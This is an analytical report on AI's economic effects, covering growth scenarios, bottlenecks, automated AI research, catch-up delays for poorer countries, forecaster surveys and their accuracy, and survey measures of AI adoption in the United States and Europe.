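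Capability (the tasks affected and the gain on each) and diffusion multiply each other, so wider use raises productivity more when capability is high. If capability stays at its modest level, raising diffusion from 20% to 60% lifts the productivity gain from about 0.7% to 2.2%. With capability at its extreme level, the same rise in diffusion lifts the gain from 4.8% to 14.4%. Moving from the modest to the extreme level multiplies the gain by nearly seven for capability and by three for diffusion, but these ratios depend on the ranges Korinek and colleagues chose, so they are weak evidence about which matters more in reality.

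Capability and use are also less separate in the data than in the model. The starting figure for tasks affected, 14% of all work, comes from records of what people use Anthropic's Claude for at work, so it measures use as a proxy for capability. The 2030 figures come from ratings of what AI could feasibly do. Some of the rise from 14% to 50% would therefore come from people finding uses for abilities AI already has, which most people would call diffusion.

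Each scenario assumes that diffusion follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, like the curves shown earlier. Rising from 10% in mid-2026 to the 2030 values requires a speed r of about 0.23 in the modest scenario, 0.51 in the substantial one and 0.74 in the extreme one. Korinek and colleagues point out that people have taken up language models faster than this, while firms took up most earlier technologies much more slowly.

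In the extreme scenario, GDP rises more than twice as much as productivity. This is because automation replaces workers with capital, mostly computers, and high returns attract more investment in that capital. The capital stock is 56% larger than it would have been. If investors could not add capital so easily, GDP might be only 21% higher, and the average wage would be 9% lower than without AI instead of 10% higher.

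Nearly all of the extra income in that scenario goes to the owners of capital. Total labour income is only 0.5% higher than without AI, because the gains of electricians and nursing assistants roughly cancel the losses of cognitive workers. Korinek and colleagues modelled only the United States, but who owns the capital would matter even more for a country that used AI widely and rented it from foreign companies. Much of the gain would show up in its GDP, but some of the income would leave the country.

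Almost all of the divergence between the scenarios comes after 2027, so weak effects in today's statistics are consistent with any of them.

### Why cheap tasks run into bottlenecks

Multiplying shares by savings works for small changes. For large ones, the result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily the economy can replace one kind of task with another. A hospital with free transcription, for example, still needs someone to change dressings. Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity at 0.5, which means that if a task becomes 10% cheaper relative to the others, people use only about 5% more of it.

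A simplified version of their model, with labour as the only input, shows what follows. At an elasticity of 0.5,

output per worker = 1 / (sum of task share × √relative cost)²

where a task's relative cost is 1 before AI and 0 if AI makes the task free.

If a narrow breakthrough makes 5% of tasks free in one country and the other 95% cost the same as before, output per worker is 1 / 0.95², or 1.108, a rise of 10.8%. A second country has mediocre AI that cuts costs by only 30%, but it uses that AI for 40% of tasks. The square root of 0.7 is 0.837, so the sum is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.837, or 0.935, and output per worker rises by 14.5%, more than in the first country.

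The next table varies the size of the saving in the first country and the breadth of use in the second.

| Saving on 5% of tasks | Rise in output | Share of tasks with a 30% saving | Rise in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.0% | 10% | 3.3% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 20% | 6.9% |
| 99% | 9.6% | 40% | 14.5% |
| 100% (free) | 10.8% | 80% | 32.3% |

In the first country, better AI soon adds little because the tasks it improves already cost so little. Once their cost has fallen by 99%, they account for about half a percent of all spending, which is the most that even perfect AI could still save. The other 95% of tasks are now the bottleneck. In the second country, each doubling of breadth slightly more than doubles the gain because fewer tasks remain to limit the rest.

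This example favours diffusion partly because of the numbers chosen. A breakthrough that made 7% of tasks free would raise output by 15.6%, more than the mediocre AI would. The elasticity matters even more. At 0.8 instead of 0.5, making 5% of tasks free would raise output by 29%, against 15% for the 30% saving on 40% of tasks. At an elasticity of one or more, free tasks could replace the others well enough to make output unlimited. Korinek and colleagues report that published estimates lie on both sides of one, and their own value is ultimately based on an estimate for three broad groups of occupations. The bottleneck is therefore a plausible assumption.

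If a country made 5% of its tasks free and a different 40% of them 30% cheaper, its output would rise by 27.8%. This is more than the two gains added together, because each improvement relieves a bottleneck that limited the other.

The example also treats AI only as a cheaper way of doing what people already do. It does not cover a breakthrough that led to a cure for Alzheimer's disease, or one that made the next breakthrough easier.

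### When AI does AI research

Someone who expects AI research to automate itself can accept that arithmetic and still reject the conclusion drawn from it. Software research is a tiny part of the economy, so making it free would add almost nothing to output directly. But it would produce better AI, which could do more research and improve AI further.

Whether this process speeds up or slows down depends on how fast ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI does all of the research on AI software, and each doubling of the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Progress then speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as much research effort as the last, and slows down if it takes more. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much effort as the last, it arrives in three quarters of the time. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 9, the third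 takes just under 7, and the infinite series would take four years. If each doubling instead takes three times as much effort as the last, the intervals grow from 12 months to 18 and then 27.

Economists call the first outcome a singularity, meaning that the growth rate becomes infinite at a finite date. No real economy could do that, so in practice growth would keep accelerating until it met a limit that the model leaves out, such as energy.

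*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to a network of research sectors and finds two feedback loops. In the technological loop, advances in one field of research help the others, as when better software helps design better chips. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of the other sectors led to a singularity within six years.

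In the earlier example, the same 5% share of tasks produced a one-off gain of 10.8%. The difference here is that AI has also taken over the research that improves it. If Davidson and colleagues are right, a country could transform its economy while using AI very narrowly, at least at first.

Research has bottlenecks too. AI might write code instantly and still have to wait for an experiment to finish. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), who is not the Jones of the scenarios paper, modelled how much AI could speed up different fields of research. In his model, the speed-up depends on the share of research tasks that AI does, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Cancer research could therefore gain much less than software design, because someone has to treat patients and wait for the results.

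By the formula from the previous example, research would go 4 times as fast if AI made half of all research tasks free, 25 times as fast at 80%, 100 times at 90%, and 10,000 times at 99%. Bottlenecks are severe while humans still do a fair share of the work, but they ease quickly as AI takes over the last tasks. This is probably the easiest way to understand the finding by Davidson and colleagues that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. Much therefore depends on the last few tasks, about which the least is known.

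Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the odds that each loop alone is enough to sustain accelerating progress at roughly 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The odds are higher for loops that involve more of the physical world, but those loops presumably also take longer, since a chip factory takes years to build. These odds are judgements, and they aren't independent of the paper just described, because Davidson works at Forethought and two of his co-authors did the mathematics behind the piece.

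The slide deck *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) quotes a bolder claim, that automating AI research would make slow adoption elsewhere unimportant. According to the quoted passage, regulation could slow AI's spread in medicine and law, but automated researchers could quickly solve any problems still preventing full automation. They might well solve the technical problems, but hospitals would still have to wait for approvals and new liability rules.

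### Investment, robots and *AI 2027*

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a three-part simulation model of the economic loop. In the first part, investment in chips and research increases "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. In the second, more effective compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks and supplies more digital workers for the tasks it can already do. In the third, those digital workers raise output, and some of the extra output goes back into chips and research.

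The limits on the pace of change in *GATE* are mostly physical. Building up capital and computing power too quickly is expensive, and users of the model can add limits such as scarce land or natural resources. They can also make investors uncertain about how much computing power full automation would need, which slows investment. A hypothetical planner makes the investment decisions to maximise people's consumption over time, without having to persuade thousands of separate institutions, such as hospital boards, to adopt AI. *GATE* is therefore more useful for estimating how fast AI could transform an economy whose institutions adopted it willingly than for estimating the economic cost of their hesitation. Epoch AI also notes that the model leaves out the supply of data and the appearance of new tasks.

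*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors published in 2025, describes a similar course of events as a narrative. AI systems at a leading American company take over coding and then AI research, and capability climbs far faster than the rest of society can adapt. The company has only a short lead over its Chinese rival, but both governments treat that lead as vital. Korinek and colleagues cite *AI 2027* as one of the accounts to compare with their extreme scenario. The narrative is good at showing how the steps might follow one another, but it can't show how likely they are. A reader who doubts that AI will take over research soon has no reason to accept the later steps.

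Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reviewed the theoretical literature and concluded that automating production is a more reliable route to very fast growth than automating research. If machines could do all the work of making things, including more machines, the economy could grow as fast as machines could copy themselves, even if nobody invented anything new. Automating research would make this happen sooner, but by itself it might not be enough for very fast growth, since ideas could keep getting harder to find.

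This gives some support to both sides. Machines that can do all the work would be a huge advance in capability, particularly in robotics. But the growth comes from using them in factories, mines and power stations, which is about the widest use possible. Trammell and Korinek don't think natural resources would prevent this growth. If land and resources kept a 5% share of income, automation could still raise the long-run growth rate more than tenfold.

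### Why the 2030 scenarios leave the feedback out

The model of Korinek and colleagues includes research, but it adds very little to AI's effect. Research spending on any given date is a fixed share of GDP, so when AI raises GDP, research spending rises in proportion. In the extreme scenario, it is about a third higher by 2030. Because ideas get harder to find, even a permanent increase of that size would raise the stock of ideas by only about 10% in the long run, and most of that gain would take decades. By 2030 the stock is only 0.6% higher than it would be without AI.

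In this model, new ideas raise the productivity of human workers but never improve AI, whose capability follows a path that Korinek and colleagues set in advance. They describe any gains from AI improving itself as hard-coded into the productivity gain per task. A reader who expects such gains can enter a higher number, but can't use the model to check whether that number is reasonable or to explain what would produce it.

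Korinek and colleagues leave out some of the feedback, partly because of the short horizon, but they don't argue that it is impossible. They call their estimate of AI's effect on innovation a likely lower bound. Anton Korinek also co-wrote the paper on explosive growth, so the two models don't come from rival camps. The scenarios estimate what a given level of capability and use would do to an economy, while the feedback models describe where capability comes from. Neither can settle whether a country should spend on research or adoption, because that depends on whether and how soon AI research can run without humans.

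### Why delay costs more when growth is fast

The comparisons so far are between economies that differ in what their AI can do or how widely they use it. In *Catch-up growth after AI*, a technical note for the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, Latham-Proença (2026) asks what happens if one country gets the same benefits as another, but later.

In his model, a firm automates a task once a machine can do it more cheaply than a worker. Machines get cheaper everywhere at the same rate. In a poorer country, though, wages are lower and machines are more expensive to run, because loans cost more, power is unreliable and engineers are scarce. Firms there therefore automate later. If machines cost ten times as much relative to wages as they do in the leading economies, and their cost halves every three years, the delay is 3 × log₂(10), or about ten years.

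Latham-Proença also checked the ten-year figure against Comin and Mestieri's data. Slow countries got the internet, personal computers and mobile phones six to eight years after fast ones. He added a few years because slow countries also used these technologies less intensively once they had them.

He then compared two futures for the same developing country, one with the delay and one without. The extra growth from AI is the same in both, but in one it arrives D years late. At any moment, the income gap between them comes from the extra growth that the country would already have had without the delay:

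log of income ratio = total AI growth boost over the last D years

A small boost to growth produces a small gap. In his central case, AI raises growth in the leading economies from 2% to 18% a year over 15 years. The gap stops widening once the delayed country also has the full boost, but nothing in the model closes it afterwards. The final gap is 16 percentage points times the ten-year delay, or 1.6 in logarithms, so the country would have been 4.95 times as rich without the delay.

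A country loses roughly one year's boost for each year of delay, so the same delay does more damage when growth is fast. The table applies his formula to the growth rates that Korinek and colleagues give for 2030 to show how much richer a country would be without the delay. It assumes that those rates last, an assumption Korinek and colleagues do not make.

| Scenario | Boost to growth (points a year) | 2-year delay | 5-year delay | 10-year delay |
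|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0.4 | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Substantial | 3.4 | 7% | 19% | 40% |
| Extreme | 13.4 | 31% | 95% | 282% |
| Latham-Proença's central case | 16 | 38% | 123% | 395% |

In the modest scenario, a government could reasonably wait ten years to see which uses of AI worked elsewhere. In the extreme scenario, even a two-year delay would mean losing a lot of output. A strong belief in breakthroughs is therefore no reason to neglect diffusion, because if a breakthrough made growth much faster, slow adoption would sacrifice more output than it does now.

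The central case deliberately makes an extreme assumption, that machines eventually take over all the work people now do. Latham-Proença took its 18% growth rate from earlier theoretical work by Korinek and Suh. If machines took over only half of that work, growth would reach 7.7%, and the country would be 1.8 times as rich without a ten-year delay as with one. The model also leaves out trade, migration and foreign investment, any of which could narrow or widen the gap.

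The weakest assumption here is that the delay stays the same while everything else speeds up. In the model, the delay shortens when costs fall faster. If machine costs halved every year instead of every three years, a tenfold disadvantage would take 3.3 years to overcome. With the same 16-point boost, the country would then be 1.7 times as rich without the delay, rather than five times. Latham-Proença accepts that a very fast takeoff and a very long delay don't fit together well.

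But cheaper machines shorten only the part of the delay caused by cost. A country still has to train nurses, connect villages to the grid and amend laws. Comin and Mestieri's finding that poorer countries keep using technologies less intensively is even more worrying, because a country that never reaches the leaders' level of use would permanently miss part of the boost. The delay can hurt rich countries too. The "frontier" in the model is wherever firms first use AI productively, so a country could build the best AI systems in the world and still lose out by adopting them late.

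## What forecasters expect, and how they have fared

Growth models require assumptions about how capable AI will become and how widely people will use it, and forecasters have estimated both. The most detailed attempt, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the American public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took an average of eight hours to complete.

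### Three levels of capability

Respondents gave odds on three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and can finish years of research in months or days.

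AI counted as having an ability only if it was as cheap and reliable as people are today. Karger and colleagues also told respondents that the scenarios described capability, not adoption, and that regulation, social norms or integration problems could delay use. A respondent could therefore consistently expect rapid progress and a nearly unchanged economy.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% probability, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters gave rapid progress 13%, and the public gave it 18%. The table shows each group's median forecasts, first overall and then assuming rapid progress. The AI experts are the company staff and policy researchers combined.

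| Forecast for the United States (%) | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth a year, 2025–2029 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| The same, if progress is rapid | 3.3 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| GDP growth a year, 2045–2049 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| The same, if progress is rapid | 3.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Adults working or seeking work, 2030 | 61 | 61 | 62 | 62 |
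| The same, if progress is rapid | 59 | 60 | 59 | 61 |
| Adults working or seeking work, 2050 | 58 | 60 | 58 | 60 |
| The same, if progress is rapid | 55 | 54 | 55 | 58 |

The economists' forecast of 2.5% growth is only about half a percentage point above most official and private forecasts, which are around 2%. Their 3.3% forecast for the rapid scenario is far below the 15.4% growth in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, even though the rapid scenario includes capable robots, which Korinek and colleagues left out.

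The share of adults working or seeking work was 62.6% in January 2025, and ageing would lower it even without AI. To isolate AI's effect, Karger and colleagues compared the economists' forecasts for 2050, which were 59.2% under slow AI progress and 55% under rapid progress. At today's population, the difference is about 11 million people, which they rounded down to 10 million.

Economists were much less sure about the rapid scenario than the median forecasts suggest. For the late 2040s, the typical economist saw a one-in-ten chance that growth would be 7% or more and the same chance that it would be 1% or less.

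The survey also asked about the share of American working hours in which people use generative AI, an estimated 3.35% in 2024. Economists expected 10.1% by 2030, or 24.2% if progress was rapid, and 40% by 2050. Superforecasters expected only 33% in 2050 even after rapid progress. On that forecast, people would still do two thirds of their work without AI twenty years after it had surpassed them at most tasks. The measure may explain some of this, since a job that AI does alone involves no human working hours. But slow and uneven diffusion was also the economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth, and they cited electricity, cars and personal computers as precedents.

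These numbers may be unreliable. Only about 3% of the experts invited finished the survey, and just two of the economists came from the group that Karger and colleagues recruited for being well known. The survey prominently displayed graphs of past growth, which may have drawn the forecasts towards the historical average.

### Do experts disagree about AI or about the economy?

Karger and colleagues wanted to know why experts' forecasts differ. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025 that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". In his view, forecasters mostly agree about diffusion and how easily AI can replace human services, but disagree about how fast capability will improve. If he is right, better evidence on capability should resolve most of the disagreement.

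To test this, Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' forecasts and broke down the variance, a measure of how spread out the forecasts are, by source. For growth to 2030, about 84% of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Disagreement about growth within the same scenario accounts for 16.1%, and disagreement about how likely the scenarios are accounts for only 0.3%.

The method could have produced the opposite result, as the paper shows with two invented forecasters. Forecaster A gives rapid AI progress a 40% chance, and expects 8% growth if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance, and expects 6% growth if it happens and 2.4% if it doesn't. Overall, A expects growth of 4.4% and B expects 2.8%. If A adopted B's odds, A's forecast would fall to 2.6%, so most of the gap comes from their disagreement about how likely rapid progress is. In this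 example, disagreement about the odds accounts for 11% of the variance and disagreement about the effects on growth accounts for 3%.

Among the real respondents, disagreement about effects was larger in every group. It was largest among the AI experts when they forecast the share of adults working or seeking work in 2050. There, disagreement about how a given level of AI capability would affect employment made up 62% of all the variance.

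However, the figure for disagreement about capability is tiny partly because the economists expect capability to have modest effects. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. Since they expect rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth, moving from 7% to 20% changes the overall forecast by 0.13 points. If rapid progress meant 15% growth, the same move would change the forecast by about 1.7 points, and disagreement about capability would matter much more.

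Karger and colleagues also had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios, because they had asked for full ranges only for the rapid one. Some disagreement about capability therefore counts as disagreement about effects. A rough calculation from the economists' median forecasts suggests that this shifts only one or two percent of the variance, too little to reverse the result. A harder problem is that two people can interpret "rapid" differently. Karger and colleagues concede that this would weaken their case against Cunningham, but they judge the effect small because respondents who departed from the scenario descriptions mostly made the same changes, assuming faster cognitive progress and slower robotics.

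In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a different set of experts a shorter version of the main study's questions in its monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The median economist in this group gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice as high as in the main study, but forecast the same 2.5% growth.

The most important disagreement among economists is about what people and firms would do with capable AI. Cunningham may still be right about the wider public debate, which includes people in the AI industry who forecast far higher growth than this sample did. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their survey may have missed the most extreme beliefs about capability.

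### What the American public expects

Korinek and colleagues put similar questions to 10,980 American adults in August 2026, asking when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. The table shows the answers for four of the tasks.

| Task | AI can already do it (%) | By 2030 (%) | Never (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine business emails and documents | 53 | 75 | 19 |
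| A working software product | 24 | 58 | 27 |
| A small online business with no employees | 19 | 52 | 32 |
| A Nobel-level scientific discovery | 12 | 39 | 40 |

The median respondent expected people to use AI at work in 2030 for 40% of the tasks it can do. Korinek and colleagues estimated from the answers about capability that AI would be able to do 44% of all work. Together, the two medians imply that AI would be used in about 18% of work. This is well above the 10% of working hours that economists expected in the other survey, though the two surveys used different measures.

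If the public's answers were used as a forecast, the disagreement over how much AI speeds up a suitable task would matter most. The 25th and 75th percentile answers differed by a factor of about three on capability (20% and 59% of work) and on use (22% and 61% of the tasks AI can do). On speed, they ranged from about 9% faster to nearly three times as fast. About 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time, while 49% expected it to cut the time by half or more.

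Korinek and colleagues' rough productivity formula shows how much each answer matters when the others are held at their medians. Going from the low to the high answer raises the gain from about 2% to 6% for capability, with a similar range for use, and from about 1% to 11% for the speed-up. People could settle some of this disagreement now by measuring how much time current AI saves.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

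In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer who had published forecasts of his own, scored 18 months of AI predictions. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) covers three different kinds of question and reports that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

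| Kind of question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Capability: LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Capability: length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
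| Revenue: OpenAI and Anthropic together, annualised | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Use: share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd's own forecasts on the first two tests were more optimistic than most. The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem of the stature of the Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them in September 2026. Todd had given this only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

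Todd blames two habits for his errors. He placed his forecasts halfway between the older, slower trend in capability and the faster one that began in 2024, but the faster trend continued. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a test as a small step, though on a steady exponential trend that doubling is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

Not everyone underestimated capability, though. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 survey respondents, mostly early in their careers, who found the survey through an AI newsletter and social media. Half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low on a cybersecurity test (62% forecast, 82% actual) and too high on a software test (88% forecast, 80.9% actual).

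Even this group badly underestimated revenue, and they predicted AI's capabilities better than people's response to it. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the total was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI notes that this explains only part of the gap. Many of them expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew nearly fivefold. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

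Long-range forecasts are also hard to reconcile with one another, so their dates are a rough guide at best. Karger and colleagues cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues (2024), whose median estimate was that AI would outperform people at all tasks by 2047. Yet in December 2024 researchers gave a later date, about 2054, for solving a single great problem in mathematics, even though doing every task would include solving it.

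### What the misses imply for growth

Even if forecasters who underestimated capability and revenue corrected their view of capability, their growth forecasts might rise only modestly. The conditional forecasts imply that if every economist in the March study became certain of rapid progress but kept the same view of its effects, their median forecast for growth to 2030 would rise from 2.5% to 3.3%. Growth would reach 15% only if they were also wrong about the effects, which benchmark scores can't show.

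Revenue is more closely tied to the economy, because customers pay only for what they expect to be useful. But $100 billion in revenue is only about a third of one percent of American GDP, and some of it comes from customers in other countries. A forecaster could therefore be wrong by a factor of two about AI companies' revenue and still be almost exactly right about GDP. Revenue can also grow because a few heavy users spend much more, which would reflect deeper use without wide diffusion.

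Todd notes that he and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and that it has had none. This is weak evidence of skill, since anyone who assumed no change would also have been right. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which covers a large tournament it held in 2022, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly. Economic growth in a rich country usually changes slowly too, so such a rule could forecast it well until the year in which AI broke the trend.

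The result on use is more informative because it concerns adoption itself, and forecasters erred in the same direction as on capability. One question proves little, but it makes the economists' forecast of 10.1% by the start of 2030 look low. Todd's 5.7% and the March study's 3.35% for 2024 appear to measure the same thing. If they do, use rose by more than two percentage points in about a year, and reaching 10.1% would take only 1.1 points a year, about half that pace. The earlier pace is uncertain, though, because the 2024 figure is the midpoint of a range from 1.3% to 5.4%. Todd expects 12% by 2027. If he is right, economists will have underestimated how quickly AI spreads through working life, even if economic growth is still close to 2.5%.

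## How far AI has spread among firms, households and institutions

Three American surveys from the end of 2025 found that 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used it, and 78% of workers had an employer that used it. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compared the surveys for the Federal Reserve and considered all three high quality. The figures differ largely because the surveys count different things. Anyone placing a country on the S-shaped curve first has to decide what to count.

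### American firms

The 18% comes from the U.S. Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) explains that it samples about 1.2 million businesses each year and divides them into six panels. It contacts one panel of about 200,000 businesses every two weeks, so each business gets the questionnaire once every twelve weeks. Answering is voluntary, and about 20,000 businesses, or one in ten, respond each time. The bureau adjusts the answers to match the country's mix of states, industries and business sizes. This adjustment can't correct for any difference in willingness to answer between businesses that use AI and similar businesses that don't.

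From September 2023, the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share answering yes rose from 3.7% to about 10% by late 2025, as Tabarrok (2026) notes in *AI and Employment*. In November 2025 the bureau changed the wording to "in any of its business functions", and the share jumped to about 17%. A bakery that used a chatbot only to write its advertisements could have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one without changing how it used AI. Ramp (2026), a payments company that publishes its own adoption index, supported the change because so much American work happens in back offices. It also quoted a Census economist who objected that the bureau would lose its record of growth since 2023.

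Under the new wording, the share rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to a table in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, published by a health-care consultancy. An executive order then required the bureau to change the question again. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that the question now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and explains in brackets that this used to be called AI. The first two results were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new name doesn't seem to have confused many people.

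Large businesses are the most likely to use AI. Willison averaged the six surveys up to early October and found a rate of 40.7% among businesses with at least 250 employees, but only 21% to 24% in each size group below 50. A large company has more chances to count as a user, since one team using AI for one purpose is enough. A firm with two employees also counts once its owner starts using a chatbot, which may be why the smallest businesses were slightly ahead of those with five to nineteen employees.

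Differences between industries are larger. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports rates of AI use above 60% in computing and publishing. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports a rate of about 14% in retail in May 2026, compared with 19.8% nationally.

Businesses also say whether they expect to use AI within six months. TechInformed, a news site, describes a study in which the US Bureau of Economic Analysis compared these expectations with what happened. In the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. They have since begun to underestimate their use. Lichtenberg reports that the share using AI in late 2026 was 2.3 percentage points higher than businesses had predicted six months earlier.

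### The European survey and the effect of wording

Eurostat, the European Union's statistics agency, annually surveys enterprises with at least ten employees. The share using AI was 7.7% in 2021, 8.1% in 2023, 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025, according to The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025).

Surveys of workers found more AI use in the United States than in Europe, but surveys of firms found the reverse. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes this mainly to differences in how the firm surveys worded their questions. Eurostat shows firms a list of eight AI technologies and asks whether they use any of them for any purpose. The old American question covered only AI used in production, so it would have missed many of the European firms that use AI. Only about 21% of those firms use it in production, while 35% use it in marketing and sales.

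In Europe, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it in production. Economists at the St. Louis Fed applied this ratio to the 7% of American firms that used AI in production in early 2025, and estimated that 34% used it for some purpose. The rate later measured with the new Census question was 17%, half the estimate, even though use had grown in the meantime. The same method would have predicted 45% if applied to the 10% rate of October 2025.

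The economists suggest that a list of eight technologies reminds firms of uses they would overlook when answering one general question. That is plausible, and special Census questionnaires covering more technologies or more business functions produced higher rates. Leaving out firms with fewer than ten employees, as Eurostat does, makes little difference. The change of wording therefore shows that the old question missed a lot of AI use, but not that American and European firms would report similar AI use if they answered the same questions.

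### What executives and payment records show

Executives report much higher rates. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta asked 1,032 of them whether their firms used any of seven kinds of technology, including language models, robotics and autonomous vehicles. Allen reports that firms using at least one of the seven employed 78% of workers, and firms using language models employed 54%. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI.

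The highest well-known figure comes from *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), a survey by the management consultancy McKinsey. Nearly nine in ten respondents said that their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function. Benaich (2026) notes in *AI adoption in 2026* that the respondents were 1,719 people in 97 countries, 36% of whom worked at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. Hardly any firms are that large, so the survey is informative about big organisations but doesn't measure adoption among all businesses in any country.

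Ramp's index measures the share of businesses that paid for an AI product in a given month, using payment data rather than survey answers. The share rose from 46.6% in December 2025 to 55.9% in September 2026. The index misses free use and covers only businesses in Ramp's data, which are probably more open to new software than the average firm, but a payment is better evidence of commitment than a survey answer.

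### Workers and households

Gallup found in August 2026 that 53% of American employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, up from 21% in 2023 (North State Journal, *How Americans use AI at work, according to new Gallup poll*, 2026). The article describes a 70-year-old Home Depot shop assistant who consults an AI assistant on his own phone about once an hour to answer customers' questions. Gallup counts him as a user, but a survey of firms would count him only if the respondent knew about this use and considered it company use.

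The other main source on workers is a quarterly survey that the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have run since 2024. Allen reports that 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025, about ten percentage points more than a year earlier. The next table combines his figures for workers with the Census Bureau's figures for firms.

| Industry, late 2025 | Firms using AI (%) | Workers using generative AI (%) |
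|---|---|---|
| Information | 37 | 70 |
| Professional services | 33 | 62 |
| Finance | 30 | 63 |
| Real estate and rental | 24 | 58 |
| Wholesale trade | 13 | 48 |
| Hotels and restaurants | 8 | 21 |

The surveys give different levels of AI use but rank the industries almost identically. This suggests the ranking is reliable, because two unreliable surveys would be unlikely to match so closely. Since software firms and banks use AI more than hotels do, a country with many of them will have a higher national rate than one with many hotels, even if each industry uses AI at the same rate in both countries.

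In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) compared generative AI with the personal computer and the internet, measuring from each technology's first mass-market product. Generative AI spread at work about as fast as the personal computer did. Overall use, including use at home, spread faster than either the computer or the internet. It is striking that generative AI did not spread faster at work, since ChatGPT was free and ran on devices that people already owned, whereas an early personal computer cost a household weeks of wages.

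Allen reports from the same quarterly survey that about half of the population used generative AI outside work in November 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a similar share of the population, 53%. Microsoft's AI user share for the United States was much lower, at 33.0%, even though it covers a later period. Microsoft's corrections to its own software data may be too small. The quarterly survey takes place online, so it may attract people who use digital products more than average. It also asks only whether people use the technology, so someone who last opened a chatbot in the spring can answer yes in November. Regular household use probably lies between the survey's figure and Microsoft's.

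### How one economy gets so many adoption rates

Suppose a town has 99 cafés with five workers each and one bank with 1,000. Only the bank uses AI, and a fifth of its staff use it themselves. The town's AI adoption rate is then 1% if measured by the share of firms that use AI, 67% by the share of workers whose employer uses it, and 13% by the share of workers who use it themselves.

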